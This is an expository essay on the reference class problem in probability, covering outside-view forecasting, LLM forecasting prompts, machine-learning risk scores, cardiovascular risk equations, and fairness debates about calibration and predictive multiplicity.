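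People who agree to take the outside view can still disagree about which class to use. Someone estimating how long a psychology textbook will take to write could use data on all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. These classes are nested, so the main difficulty is finding enough cases. Disputes are harder to settle when the classes aren't nested. For example, someone judging a forecast of severe damage from climate change could class it with the findings of mainstream science, which are usually right, or with predictions of global catastrophe, many of which have failed. Forecasters call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" because each side can answer the other's class with one of its own.

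In this example, both classes are also poor substitutes for examining the evidence. A failed prediction about oil supplies is weak evidence about how carbon dioxide affects temperature. Knowing how a forecast was made helps us judge which past forecasts resemble it, so the outside view depends partly on the inside view. For transport projects, officials can limit disputes over the choice of class by fixing the classes before anyone proposes a particular railway or tram line, so that promoters can't choose a class because it makes their own project look cheap. This works less well for unusual events, for which nobody has prepared a class.

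### Asking a language model to weigh several classes

A forecaster who can't choose between classes might estimate the rate in each and give more weight to the more informative ones. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving language models instructions of this kind makes their forecasts more accurate. They gave four 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) 100 questions about events in December 2024. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of 37 other prompts added an instruction or changed the wording.

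One prompt told the models to think of different reference classes, estimate the probability for each, and combine the estimates according to how informative each class was about the case. It improved the average Brier score by only 0.004 over the control, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Judging by the reported uncertainty, the true improvement is unlikely to be much more than 0.015.

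A simpler prompt asked for the historical frequency of similar events and then for an adjustment to fit the case. It improved the score by 0.011, and a prompt that asked how many of 100 similar cases would have the outcome improved it by 0.014. Neither improvement was statistically significant in the main analysis, which accounted for differences between questions and models, but both were significant in a simpler analysis that did not. A prompt that told the models to start with a prior probability and update it step by step worsened the score by 0.030, which was significant in both analyses.

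These results don't show that weighing several classes is a bad way to forecast. The models may have already considered similar events without being told to, or they may have followed the instruction badly. Schoenegger and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction but didn't assess the classes the models chose. The questions also differed in how much the choice of class mattered. One asked whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on December 15 than on December 8, for which past Decembers are an obvious class. Another asked whether X, the social media company, would declare bankruptcy in 2024. A model could compare X with other social media companies, heavily indebted companies, or companies that had recently changed owners. Under the prompt, the model had to weight each class by how informative it was, with no guidance on how to judge that.

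## Does a machine-learning model escape the problem?

A developer trains a machine-learning model on records of many people, each listing the person's features (recorded attributes such as age or smoking) and outcome. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the outcomes closely, so the developer doesn't have to specify how much weight to give each class. For a new person, the model produces a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 offered as that person's probability of the outcome. Nobody names a reference class, so the model may seem to avoid the problem.

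### How training groups people

A decision tree groups people openly. It sorts them by a series of yes-or-no questions, and everyone who ends up in the same final group, or leaf, gets that group's base rate as a score. Take the version of Anna's records in which 4 of the 20 people who both smoke and run had the event. A common training algorithm tries each possible question and keeps the one that most improves the Brier score. Giving everyone the population's 10% scores 0.0900. Splitting people by running improves this only to 0.0897, but splitting them by smoking improves it to 0.0800, so the tree splits by smoking first. If it then splits both groups by running, it has four leaves:

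| Leaf | People | Had the event | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who run | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Other smokers | 1,980 | 596 | 30.1% |
| Runners who don't smoke | 980 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Everyone else | 7,020 | 354 | 5.0% |

Anna's score is then 20%. But developers usually set a minimum leaf size. If the minimum is 50 people, the tree can't separate the smokers who run from the other smokers, and Anna's score is 30%. A developer who chooses 50 has decided that data from 20 people isn't reliable enough, a judgment that Reichenbach's advice left open.

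Logistic regression, another standard model, adds up a contribution from each feature to get the logarithm of the odds. With one term for smoking and one for running, it gives Anna 28%, the same as the random-worlds method, because it makes the same assumption about how the two combine. The count of 4 in 20 does not affect this score, because training only matches the model's predicted totals to the actual number of events among smokers, among runners and in the whole population. If the developer adds a third term for people who both smoke and run, her score falls to 20%.

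Other models compare people more loosely. A nearest-neighbour model averages the outcomes of, say, the 50 people most like Anna, and the developer has to decide whether a difference of ten years in age matters more than a difference of ten cigarettes a day. A neural network learns its own measure of similarity. It passes each person's features through layers of simple calculations, and each layer turns them into new features. People whose final features are close together get similar scores. The data help determine who counts as similar, but so do the network's design and the way the developer trains it.

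Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert conclude that training a model only automates the search for groups and doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Anna's records support this conclusion, since reasonable models give her estimates of 20%, 28% or 30% from the same data.

### Groups that are too broad or too small

The conflict between narrowness and precision also arises in machine learning. A model can overfit if its groups are too small, or underfit if they are so broad that they hide real differences between people. Developers usually look for the best compromise by holding back some records during training and choosing the settings that best predict those records.

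This works well for large groups but hardly helps Anna. Suppose the true rate among smokers who run is 20%. Within that group, a model that predicts 30% has an expected squared error 0.01 higher than one that predicts 20%. But the group is 1 in 500 of the population, so the overall Brier score rises by only 0.00002. Comparing the two models directly within the group isn't much better. If the held-back records include another 20 smokers who run, the model that predicts 20% will fail to beat the one that predicts 30% about 37% of the time, because by chance five or more of the 20 will have the event.

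### From group to individual, and back

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) distinguishes two directions of reasoning. Reasoning from group to individual applies a group's rate to a member, as a decision tree does. This is justified if we have no information that distinguishes the person from the rest of the group. Dawid calls the rate among people who match someone on a chosen list of attributes an "individualized risk". He doesn't think it is the person's individual risk, because a different list would give a different number. He also sees little evidence that the rate stabilizes as the list grows.

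Dawid gives the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail this one. Each estimate is reasonable for someone who has only those results, but the two will usually differ. Someone with every student's results in every exam should use them all, though Dawid says it is far from obvious how. A machine-learning model could have one term for each student's ability and another for each exam's difficulty. This would combine both kinds of evidence, but it assumes that ability and difficulty add up in the same way for everyone, as smoking and running do in the simpler logistic regression.

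In reasoning from individual to group, we start with a probability for each case, from any source, and check these probabilities against frequencies in groups. Dawid uses the example of a weather forecaster. The weakest test requires the average forecast to match the share of days on which it rains. The strongest requires them to match on every set of days that someone could pick out using only the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the days go on. Group frequencies then almost determine the individual probabilities, without anyone choosing a single reference class.

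The same approach works for a machine-learning model's scores, but Dawid's result helps Anna very little. It applies only in the long run, so changing the scores of any finite number of people, including Anna, would not make the model fail a test. No forecasting method is guaranteed in advance to pass every test. The probabilities also depend on the information used. If a forecaster who knows only past rain gives some days a 40% chance of rain, one who also knows the wind and temperature would give some of those days a higher chance and others a lower one, averaging 40%. If the records contain only smoking and running, the right scores are the long-run rates in the tree's four leaves, and Anna's is again estimated from the 20 people who both smoke and run.

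Dawid suggests that forecasters may do better to use only a few characteristics, perhaps ones specified by law. Their forecasts would fit each person less closely but would be more likely to match the rates in the groups those characteristics define.

### Can deep networks use everything?

The philosopher Oliver Buchholz argued in 2023 that deep neural networks, which have many layers, can sometimes avoid this compromise. Buchholz is concerned with making accurate predictions, not with finding a person's true probability. The argument connects three properties of deep learning with the traditional requirements for a reference class:

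- Modern datasets have very many features, so a network can start from an extremely narrow description of each case.
- They also have very many records, which makes the statistics more reliable.
- Training tends to find simple solutions that give little or no weight to irrelevant features, so the network ends up with something like Salmon's homogeneous class.

Statisticians traditionally expected a model with so many features to overfit. As a model becomes more flexible, its errors on new cases usually fall and then rise. But Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that the errors can fall again once a model is flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly. Some very large networks make no errors on their training data and still predict new cases well. Buchholz's main example is image classification, where a picture may have more pixels than the dataset has pictures.

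This is a good answer to the claim that using many features must lead to overfitting, but it is less convincing as an answer to Anna's problem. The pixels of a photograph nearly always determine whether it shows a cat, so the rate of cats among pictures exactly like it is close to 0 or 100%. But Anna's features leave her outcome uncertain. A network that fit the medical records perfectly would have to give every patient in them a score of 0 or 1, so it would be no more useful to her than a class of one.

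Perfect accuracy on the training data also doesn't show that a network has found all the relevant features, since large networks can memorize even randomly shuffled outcomes. Accuracy on new cases is better evidence, but that accuracy is an average over many people. Buchholz accepts that the argument covers only some settings, and that it fails if training stops at a poor solution or if tiny changes to the input can make the network's predictions wrong.

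### What data can't guarantee about an exact profile

Anna might at least want a margin of error for her own score. In 2007, the psychologist Stephen Hart and colleagues tried to calculate one for violence risk scores using the Wilson formula with a sample size of one. In their example of a card game that a player wins 75% of the time, the formula gives an interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid calls this a misuse of the formula. The success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, and an interval doesn't usefully describe that kind of variation.

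It makes more sense to look for an interval around the rate among all the people, past and future, who share Anna's exact profile of features. But if the profile includes precise measurements such as weight and blood pressure, probably no two people in the records share one. Suppose 30% of the people in the records had the event. Everyone may have had a 30% probability, or 30% of the profiles may make the event certain and the rest make it impossible, with the two kinds so finely mixed that similar people's outcomes don't help predict anyone's. If each profile appears only once, the records would look the same in both cases. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) proves that when no exact profile recurs, intervals that are valid without any assumptions about the data have a minimum width that doesn't shrink as more records are collected.

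A similar limit applies to predictions of quantities. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. Existing methods can guarantee that such ranges will be right for 95% of patients overall, as long as new patients come from the same population as the old ones. But if patients under 25 make up less than 5% of patients, the ranges could be wrong for every one of them.

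The stronger guarantee is useless. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that a method that guarantees 95% coverage for every exact profile, whatever the data are like, must give ranges of infinite average length for almost all profiles that don't recur. This is because finite data can't rule out that something unusual happens at exactly one patient's profile.

Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every possible group that contains at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to give everyone ranges wide enough for 99.5% coverage. The ranges are then wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if all the errors fall in one group containing 10% of patients, they affect only 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. They get more useful results by guaranteeing coverage only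 for a limited collection of groups, such as groups of patients who are close together on some measure of similarity, but someone has to choose the measure.

A model can still predict well. If similar people have similar probabilities, and the model measures similarity in the right way, it can learn a lot about Anna from people who don't share her exact profile. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several methods that accept a weaker guarantee, including one that adds an assumption about how prediction errors are distributed. A deep network's tendency to find simple solutions is also an assumption of this kind. It evidently works for photographs, but whether it works for smokers who run depends on how their bodies respond to exercise.

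### Building a class around one person

Most models learn one set of rules for everyone. Huang and Juba (2025), in *Personalized Prediction by Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution*, instead start with the person who needs a prediction. Their algorithm searches for both a group that includes this person and a simple rule that makes as few errors as possible within that group. The rule typically uses about two features. The group must contain some minimum share of the population, because otherwise the algorithm could always avoid errors by choosing a group of one.

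The search is hard even when a perfect group exists. Juba and Li showed in 2020 that no efficient algorithm can solve it for all kinds of data if the permitted groups include those defined by conditions joined with "and", such as people who smoke and run and are over 50. Huang and Juba make the problem manageable by restricting the data and the groups. The features must follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve. Each group must be a halfspace, which consists of everyone whose weighted sum of features falls on one side of a cut-off.

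Even then, the guarantee is weak. If the best available rule and group have an error rate of opt, the algorithm's error rate is at most roughly a constant times opt^(1/4). If opt is 1%, this upper limit is about 32% times the constant.

The algorithm did better in practice than this suggests. Huang and Juba tested it on five medical datasets against a single simple rule for everyone. It tied on one dataset and made fewer errors on the other four, although the improvement was statistically significant on only two. On thyroid data, for example, its error rate was 3.8%, compared with 5.8% for the single rule. Ordinary logistic regression did significantly better than both, at 2.0%, but its predictions are harder for a doctor to understand.

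The method finds the class in which a simple rule works best, which isn't necessarily the class that best represents the person. Suppose the permitted groups in Anna's records are everyone, smokers and runners. Predicting that nobody will have the event is wrong for 10% of people overall, 30% of smokers and 5% of runners, so the method would put Anna with the runners. It would choose that group because runners' outcomes are easier to predict, but that doesn't make 5% a better estimate of her own risk.

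### The population behind the score

A model's training population is also a reference class, even if the model uses thousands of features. Suppose a hospital where 20% of patients have some outcome trains a model, and the model gives a patient a score of 30%. A second hospital, where only 10% of patients have the outcome, wants to use the same model. Assume that patients with the outcome have the same mix of features at both hospitals, and that patients without it do too. The second hospital can then correct the score using odds:

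1. The score of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.429.
2. The first hospital's base rate corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The patient's features therefore multiply the odds by 0.429/0.25, or 1.71.
3. The second hospital's base rate corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.71 gives 0.190, which is a probability of 16%.

The same features give a probability of 30% at one hospital and 16% at the other. The correction fails if the hospitals differ in other ways. For example, if the second hospital has fewer cases because it treats high-risk patients early, its patients with the outcome may have different features from those at the first.

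This problem affects the formulas that American doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The older pooled cohort equations came from studies of mostly Black and White participants. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, based on the records of more than 3 million people. PREVENT leaves out race and adds kidney function and body mass index, and its fullest version also includes blood sugar and how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is.

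PREVENT usually gives people much lower risk figures than the older equations do. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* reports an average risk among 50,123 primary care patients of 7.5% with the older equations and 3.6% with PREVENT. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* reports that the full version of PREVENT gives lower figures for 97% of the people studied, by an average of 6.35 percentage points.

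Much of the difference comes from the populations. In *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) note that the older equations overestimate risk in today's population by 40% to 80%. But more people now take statins, which lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks. A model trained on recent patients therefore partly predicts what happens to people who will start treatment.

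In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025) followed 193,885 Californians who weren't taking statins at the start. Over the next ten years, 49% of them filled at least one statin prescription. The table shows what happened to people whose predicted risk was between 7.5% and 10%. The PREVENT and PCE equations put different people in this range.

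| Group | PREVENT: average prediction | PREVENT: observed | Older equations: average prediction | Older equations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6% | 8.1% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| No statin during follow-up | 8.6% | 13.5% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Statin during follow-up | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 3.0% |

PREVENT is more accurate for the whole population, but the older equations are more accurate for people who took no statins. The two differ mainly in the level of risk they assign and are almost equally good at ranking people. With either one, a randomly chosen person who had a heart attack or stroke had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 72% of the time.

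Lee and colleagues argue that someone deciding whether to start a statin needs to know their risk without one, which favours the older equations. But the comparison probably exaggerates PREVENT's error, because anyone who had a heart attack before filling a first prescription counted as untreated, which raises the untreated group's observed rate. People who took statins may also have differed from those who didn't in ways the equations don't account for.

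The American blood pressure guideline adopted PREVENT in 2025, and the cholesterol guideline did so in March 2026. If the old threshold for statins had stayed in place, the number of people eligible would have fallen by 78% among the primary care patients who weren't already taking them. But the 2026 guideline lowered the threshold for intermediate risk from 7.5% to 5% and added other grounds for treatment, such as kidney disease and a high 30-year risk. Spitz and colleagues estimate that the share of American adults aged 30 to 79 who are eligible for statins rose from 39.8% to 54.3%, even though PREVENT gives most people a lower risk.

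## Does a calibrated score mean the same thing for everyone?

A risk score can be right on average but wrong for particular groups, as PREVENT's was for Californians who took no statins. Statisticians call a risk score calibrated if, among the people given a score of r, a share r have the outcome. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r for every score r,

where s(X) is the score of person X, and Y is 1 if that person has the outcome and 0 otherwise.

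This is a weak requirement. A model that gave everyone in Anna's records a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated, because 10% of them had the event, but it would be no help in telling smokers from runners. Many researchers therefore ask for calibration within groups, which requires

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r, X ∈ d) = r

for every score r and every group d in a chosen collection, such as men and women. (A weaker version requires only that the rate at each score be the same in every group, whether or not it equals the score.) The constant score of 0.1 fails this test for smokers and for runners.

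### A hundred people with the same score

Suppose a model gives 100 people a score of 0.4, and 40 of them have the outcome.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 2 of 25 (8%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 30 or over | 18 of 25 (72%) | 12 of 25 (48%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| All ages | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

At this score, the model is calibrated for men and for women but not for either age group. For a woman of 25, the rate is 40% if we class her with women, 20% if we class her with people under 30, and 32% if we class her with women under 30. A clinic that treats everyone with a score above 0.3 would treat all 100 people, including the young men, only 8% of whom have the outcome.

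As in Anna's records, the totals don't determine the rates in the overlaps. In the table, sex makes a large difference at both ages, but in opposite directions, so the effects cancel out. Calibration by sex therefore shows only that knowing a person's sex adds nothing if you know only their score. A doctor who also knows the person's age may still need to know their sex.

### The "same meaning" view

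Researchers often explain calibration within groups by saying that a score means the same thing whichever group a person is in. This idea became important in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, counting scores of 5 or more out of 10 as high risk. The false positive rate, which is the share of defendants with no new arrest who had high-risk scores, was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated, since Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at roughly the same rate.

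Both sides had their figures right. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that a score calibrated in this way can't also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, unless the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect. In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. People who cared about fairness had to decide which measure mattered more, and the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone seemed to favour calibration.

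In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) takes the claim to mean that a given score should have the same evidential value regardless of a person's group. Hedden imagines people who each get a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, and room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the results match the labels, each room gets 10 heads and 10 tails, but the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 tails in room A and 4 of the 10 in room B.

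The algorithm is obviously fair to both rooms, yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria of fairness that Hedden considers. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which Hedden concludes may be necessary for fairness.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) defends calibration more firmly. Suppose 80% of white defendants with a score of 8 are later rearrested, but only 60% of Black defendants with that score are. A judge who doesn't know this and detains everyone with a score of 8 or more would needlessly detain 40% of the Black defendants who score 8 and 20% of the white ones. This has the same effect as openly setting a lower threshold for Black defendants. Long argues that once decision-makers have chosen appropriate thresholds, a fair procedure must use calibrated scores. Long doesn't think calibration is enough, because the thresholds may be wrong or the tool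 may be less accurate than it could be.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, agrees that a score with equal predictive accuracy means the same thing for each group, but does not defend calibration as a requirement of fairness. Hellman argues that equal predictive accuracy bears on what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how we act, and so considers the measure ill-suited to fairness. Hellman instead treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness.

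### Hu's argument

The philosopher Lily Hu thinks that both the defenders and the explainers have made a mistake. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, calls their shared idea the Same Meaning picture, and also finds it in the work of the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who describes calibrated scores as communicating the same average risk whatever a person's group. The argument runs as follows:

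1. Every real person belongs to many groups.
2. Any imperfect model is miscalibrated in some group, because we can always form a group from the people it got wrong. Of the 100 people with a score of 0.4, for example, the 40 who had the outcome form a group with a rate of 100%.
3. Each person therefore belongs to some groups in which the scores are calibrated and others in which they aren't.
4. To interpret a person's score as their probability, we have to decide which of these groups to use. Calibration by race or sex doesn't tell us that race or sex is the right choice.

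Hu illustrates this with Emily, a white woman of 20 who has a score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the rate is 80% for Black people and white people, for 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, and for each combination of race and age, such as white 20-year-olds. But it is 92.5% for men, 67.5% for women, and 70% for white women of 20. Emily's score could therefore correspond to a probability of 80%, 67.5% or 70%. Jamal, a Black man of 35, has the same score, and the rate for people who match him on all three features is 80%. Their scores "mean the same thing" if we compare them by race or age, but not if we compare them by sex.

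Adding "on average" doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which group to average over. If calibration by race were enough to determine what everyone's score means, race would have to be the right reference class for every person. Then learning that Jamal was over 65 or that Emily had a disability should not change anyone's estimate of their risk, which is very implausible.

Hu also argues that the Same Meaning picture would fail even if the reference class problem were solved, because anyone with a general method for finding each person's right class could look up the rate in that class and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score. This argument seems to overlook that a judge usually sees a score but not the data behind it. Even if the developer had found the right class for every defendant, the judge would still need assurance that the scores matched the rates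 in those classes, and that match would be a form of calibration.

### Could the claim be about groups?

A defender of calibration might accept all this about Emily but reply that the claim was only about groups. The claim would then be that women's scores as a whole mean the same as men's, or that a randomly chosen woman has the same expected risk as a randomly chosen man with the same score.

Hu answers that there are no "woman scores" for such a claim to describe. The model scores individuals, who are women but also have an age, a race and other traits. We can average their scores, but the average woman isn't a person whom anyone could treat fairly or unfairly. The guarantee is also much weaker than the original one. It means that the errors for women cancel out, which doesn't help a judge interpret Emily's score and may not reassure Emily.

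The group claim is still true, and it can matter to an official planning for large numbers of people, but the "same meaning" view was supposed to help someone decide one case.

The other reply concerns a different kind of fairness. Hedden is concerned with unfairness to an individual because of their group membership, which lies somewhere between unfairness to an individual for any reason and unfairness to a whole group. On the interpretation Hedden favours for algorithms, this kind of unfairness occurs only if a person's group membership causes or explains how the algorithm treats them.

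Hu objects that this reply still assumes the chosen group determines what the score means. It also assumes that when someone's score is wrong and their group's scores are miscalibrated, group membership explains the error. Suppose the model in the table gives the young men too high a score because it leaves out past illnesses, which are more common among older people. The scores would be miscalibrated by both age and past illness, and we couldn't tell from the figures alone which explains the error. Hu accepts that group membership sometimes is the explanation, for example if a minority is small and the usual patterns don't hold for it. Showing this requires evidence about the model and about society as well as the rates.

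Hedden could accept that miscalibration doesn't prove this kind of unfairness and still treat miscalibration as a reason to investigate. Hu leaves room for this diagnostic use of calibration. But it would no longer follow that a model must be calibrated to be fair.

### Other measures and simplified cases

Hu extends the argument to any statistical measure that compares groups but is meant to show fairness to individuals. One example is the philosopher Benjamin Eva's criterion of base rate tracking, which requires differences between groups' average scores to match differences between their base rates. Eva thinks it is unfair to treat white loan applicants as much less likely to default than Black applicants if the two groups default equally often. Hu shares that intuition, but points out that applying it to two particular applicants assumes that race is the right reference class for both.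 If Eva's criterion is only about groups, it has the same weakness as the group version of the claim about meaning.

Eva also offers an example against calibration. A model scores drivers by their credit rating alone, giving 5% to those with good credit and 10% to those with bad credit. The true accident rate is 3.75% for all young drivers, 2.5% for old drivers with good credit and 5% for old drivers with bad credit. Relative to young drivers with the same score, the model therefore scores old drivers too harshly if they have good credit and too leniently if they have bad credit. Eva considers the model fair because the two errors offset each other. Hu replies that leniency towards old drivers with bad credit does not help an old driver with good credit. The model also seems unfair to young drivers, since it separates them by a credit rating that makes no difference to their accident rate.

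An example from Long shows a similar problem with false positive rates. A teacher grades two sections of a course. In the first, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in the second the numbers are reversed. In both, 80% of the papers that get a B deserve it. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, so 2 of the 20 A papers in the first wrongly get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in the second. Filbert, who wrote one of those four, complains that being in the second section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

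Long rejects the complaint because a B is equally reliable in both sections. But Filbert mistakenly assumed that his section determined his own risk of a wrong grade, and the 80% figure doesn't determine it either. If the teacher tends to undervalue short papers and Filbert wrote one, his risk was higher than either calculation suggests.

Hu thinks philosophers overlooked the reference class problem partly because they reason from cases like these. Long's students have a section and a deserved grade, and Hedden's people have a room and a coin. Only one group could matter for each person, so nobody needs to ask which group to use. The coin's label also contains everything relevant to the prediction, whereas no defendant has a label giving the chance of rearrest. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a related objection to Hedden, that the coin algorithm predicts from each person's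 own data while most machine-learning models predict from data about other people.

Simplified cases can also influence our judgments of fairness. Eva's model may seem acceptable because the example gives it little to use besides age and credit, but a real insurer would have many other facts about each driver. Hu doesn't want philosophers to give up such cases, and the example of Emily is itself one. But a conclusion about people with one or two features may not hold for people with hundreds.

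### What if the groups must be visible in the data?

Hu's paper doesn't seem to have received a detailed published reply so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* presents it as a challenge to Hedden and summarizes it as claiming that only a perfectly accurate algorithm can be calibrated across all the groups people belong to. That claim is the most vulnerable part of the argument, because it relies on groups that nobody could identify until the outcomes were known.

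Hedden defines calibration by expected rates rather than actual outcomes. Before anyone tosses the coins, every group we could form from people with a label of 0.75 has an expected rate of 75%. The algorithm is therefore calibrated in all of these groups, although it gets 12 of the 40 predictions wrong. To find a group in which it fails, we would have to wait for the tosses and collect the people whose coins landed tails. Salmon excluded such groups from the test for a homogeneous class. There is good reason to exclude them here too, because a judge can't use a group to interpret a score if identifying its members requires knowing who will be rearrested.

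With this restriction, calibration in every group no longer requires perfect predictions. Suppose the only recorded features are sex and age, and treat the rates in the table as the true long-run rates. A model could give young men a score of 0.08, young women 0.32, older men 0.72 and older women 0.48. It would be calibrated in every group defined by sex and age, even though it couldn't tell which young women would have the outcome. More generally, *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) identifies the Bayes optimal predictor, which gives each person the true rate for their exact features, as the only predictor that is trustworthy for every individual.

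Hu's main conclusion still holds because it doesn't depend on the claim about perfect predictors. Emily's race, age and sex are all in the data, but calibration by race and age still does not settle what her score means. Her case is therefore a counterexample to the claim that calibration by race alone makes two people's scores mean the same thing.

Even the improved model's scores have a settled meaning only for someone who has no information beyond the model's inputs. Suppose 5 of the 25 young women have diabetes, which the records don't include, and 4 of those 5 have the outcome. Then 4 of the other 20 have the outcome, so the rates are 80% with diabetes and 20% without, although all 25 women have a score of 0.32. A doctor who knows which women have diabetes shouldn't interpret all 25 scores the same way. This fits Hájek's view that a probability always depends on a condition, which here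 is the list of recorded features.

Small samples are a problem here too. With 20 yes-or-no features instead of two, there are more than a million possible profiles, most with few or no people in them. In practice, developers can check only some groups. Multicalibration, for example, requires predictions to match observed rates in every group in a chosen collection. Developers can also search the data for groups in which a model does badly, as *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) does for medical risk models. Hu grants that covering more groups may make individual predictions more accurate, but each person will still belong to groups that nobody checked.

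Checking calibration by race or sex is still worthwhile because it can show that a score is wrong for some smaller group, though it can't show that the score is right for all of them. If women with a score of 0.8 have a true rate of 0.6, then any way of dividing those women must leave at least one group with a rate below 0.8. If their rate is exactly 0.8, the smaller groups may all have that rate, or they may have very different rates that average to 0.8.

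## Why do equally accurate models disagree about the same person?

Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity. The three models that gave Anna scores of 20%, 28% and 30% (two decision trees and a logistic regression) all have an overall Brier score of 0.0800, because their predictions differ noticeably for only 20 people in 10,000.

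In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described how different models can be about equally accurate, and he named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give believable but incompatible accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set consists of all the models of some type whose error rate is within a small margin of the best model's. For most types of model, nobody can list the whole set, so researchers train many models and keep those within the margin.

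### How one dataset produces many models

Two models may make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. The model a developer ends up with often depends on choices that have little to do with the people in the data.

Some of these choices are random. A neural network starts with random settings and processes the records in a random order, so two training runs on the same data can produce different rules. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) trained language models repeatedly on the same task, changing only the random seed, the number that determines these random steps. For each task and type of model, they kept 100 versions with error rates within three percentage points of the best, and these versions still disagreed about some cases.

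Developers make other choices deliberately. If smokers tend to have poor lung function, a model might predict almost as well from lung function as from cigarettes per day, but the two versions would give different predictions for a heavy smoker with excellent lungs. The type of model also affects predictions, as Anna's three scores show, and so does data cleaning. If some records lack a weekly mileage, one developer may delete them while another fills in the average, so their models will be trained on slightly different data.

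Even the choice of training years can change a person's score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict admission to a selective American university. They used the same method and features for both, but trained one on applicants from a single year and the other on applicants from two years. The models were about equally accurate, yet they gave different scores on a ten-point scale to 73.2% of 19,545 new applicants.

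### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two measures of predictive multiplicity in 2020. Both compare a baseline model, such as the one a developer plans to use, with equally good competing models. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model's prediction differs from the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

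Suppose a lender has three models that predict whether applicants will default on a loan, and each is right about seven of these ten people:

| Applicant | Would default? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) |
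| 6, 7 and 8 | No | No | No | No |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | No (wrong) |

Suppose A is the baseline. B's predictions differ from A's for applicants 1 and 3, and C's differ for applicants 1, 2, 4 and 5. At least one competitor therefore differs from A on five of the ten people, so the ambiguity is 50%. Switching to B would change two predictions and switching to C would change four, so the discrepancy is the larger share, 40%. Ambiguity is never lower than discrepancy, because it counts everyone whose prediction any competitor would change.

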